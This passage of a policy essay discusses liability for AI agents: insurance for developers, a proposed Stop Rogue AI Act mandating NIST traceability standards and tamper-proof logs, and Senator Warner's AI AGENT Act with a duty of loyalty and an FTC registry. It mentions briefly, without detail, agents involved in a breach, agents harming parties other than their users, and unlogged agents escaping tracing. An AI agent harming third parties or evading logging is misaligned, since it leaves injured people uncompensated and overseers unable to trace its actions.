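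This approach therefore suits a handful of large developers better than it would suit every company that uses an agent. A small retailer could not afford cover for a catastrophe and seldom has the power to cause one. The marketplace could instead buy a modest group policy for its members. An open-weight developer might have to insure a model before publishing it, but the premium would have to cover uses the developer could neither see nor stop. If the law exempted such developers, others would have to pay for the harm caused by open-weight models.

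### Mandatory traceability and Warner's bill

Every approach so far depends on someone proving which agent did what. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. The bill would direct NIST to write security standards for agents. Forkast adds that the standards would include up-to-date inventories of agents, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and records tying each agent to its developer and vendor. NIST would have a year to write them, and federal civilian agencies would apply them in their security programmes.

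Reliable logs would help careful firms defend themselves and injured firms prove their claims. Firms would also take more care if they expected investigators to trace failures back to them. But if the broker is insolvent, an injured firm may not be paid in full even when the records prove its claim. Logs also cost money to store and can expose customers' data and trade secrets.

A small deployer could meet such standards cheaply if the marketplace kept the records. Someone running an open-weight model at home could switch logging off, so the standards would work best where a website or payment service can turn away agents that lack records. Private firms would have to follow NIST's standards only if another law or a contract required it, so it matters whether the marketplace's terms include them.

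Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act approaches traceability from the consumer's side. Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft aims to let agents securely use a range of online platforms, require them to be loyal to their users, strictly limit their use of personal data, and make them easy for users to replace, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of companies that sell agent software and certify their privacy and security protections. People could use the registry to establish that a human owns an agent.

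Senator Warner's bill is mainly about competition and trust. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) hopes that truly independent agents could help people avoid manipulative website designs and find better deals. A duty of loyalty would give providers a reason not to let sellers pay for an agent's recommendation. But the duty protects only the agent's own user, so a loyal agent can still harm the other people it deals with.

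Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open who is liable for agents' errors. The bill therefore doesn't ensure that anyone can pay for them. It is also largely not meant for cases like the duplicate order, in which each agent acted for a business. Certification might favour large providers, because the requirements would be harder to meet for small companies and for volunteers who maintain open-source agents. If platforms admitted only registered agents, people who run their own agents could lose the access that the bill is supposed to give them.
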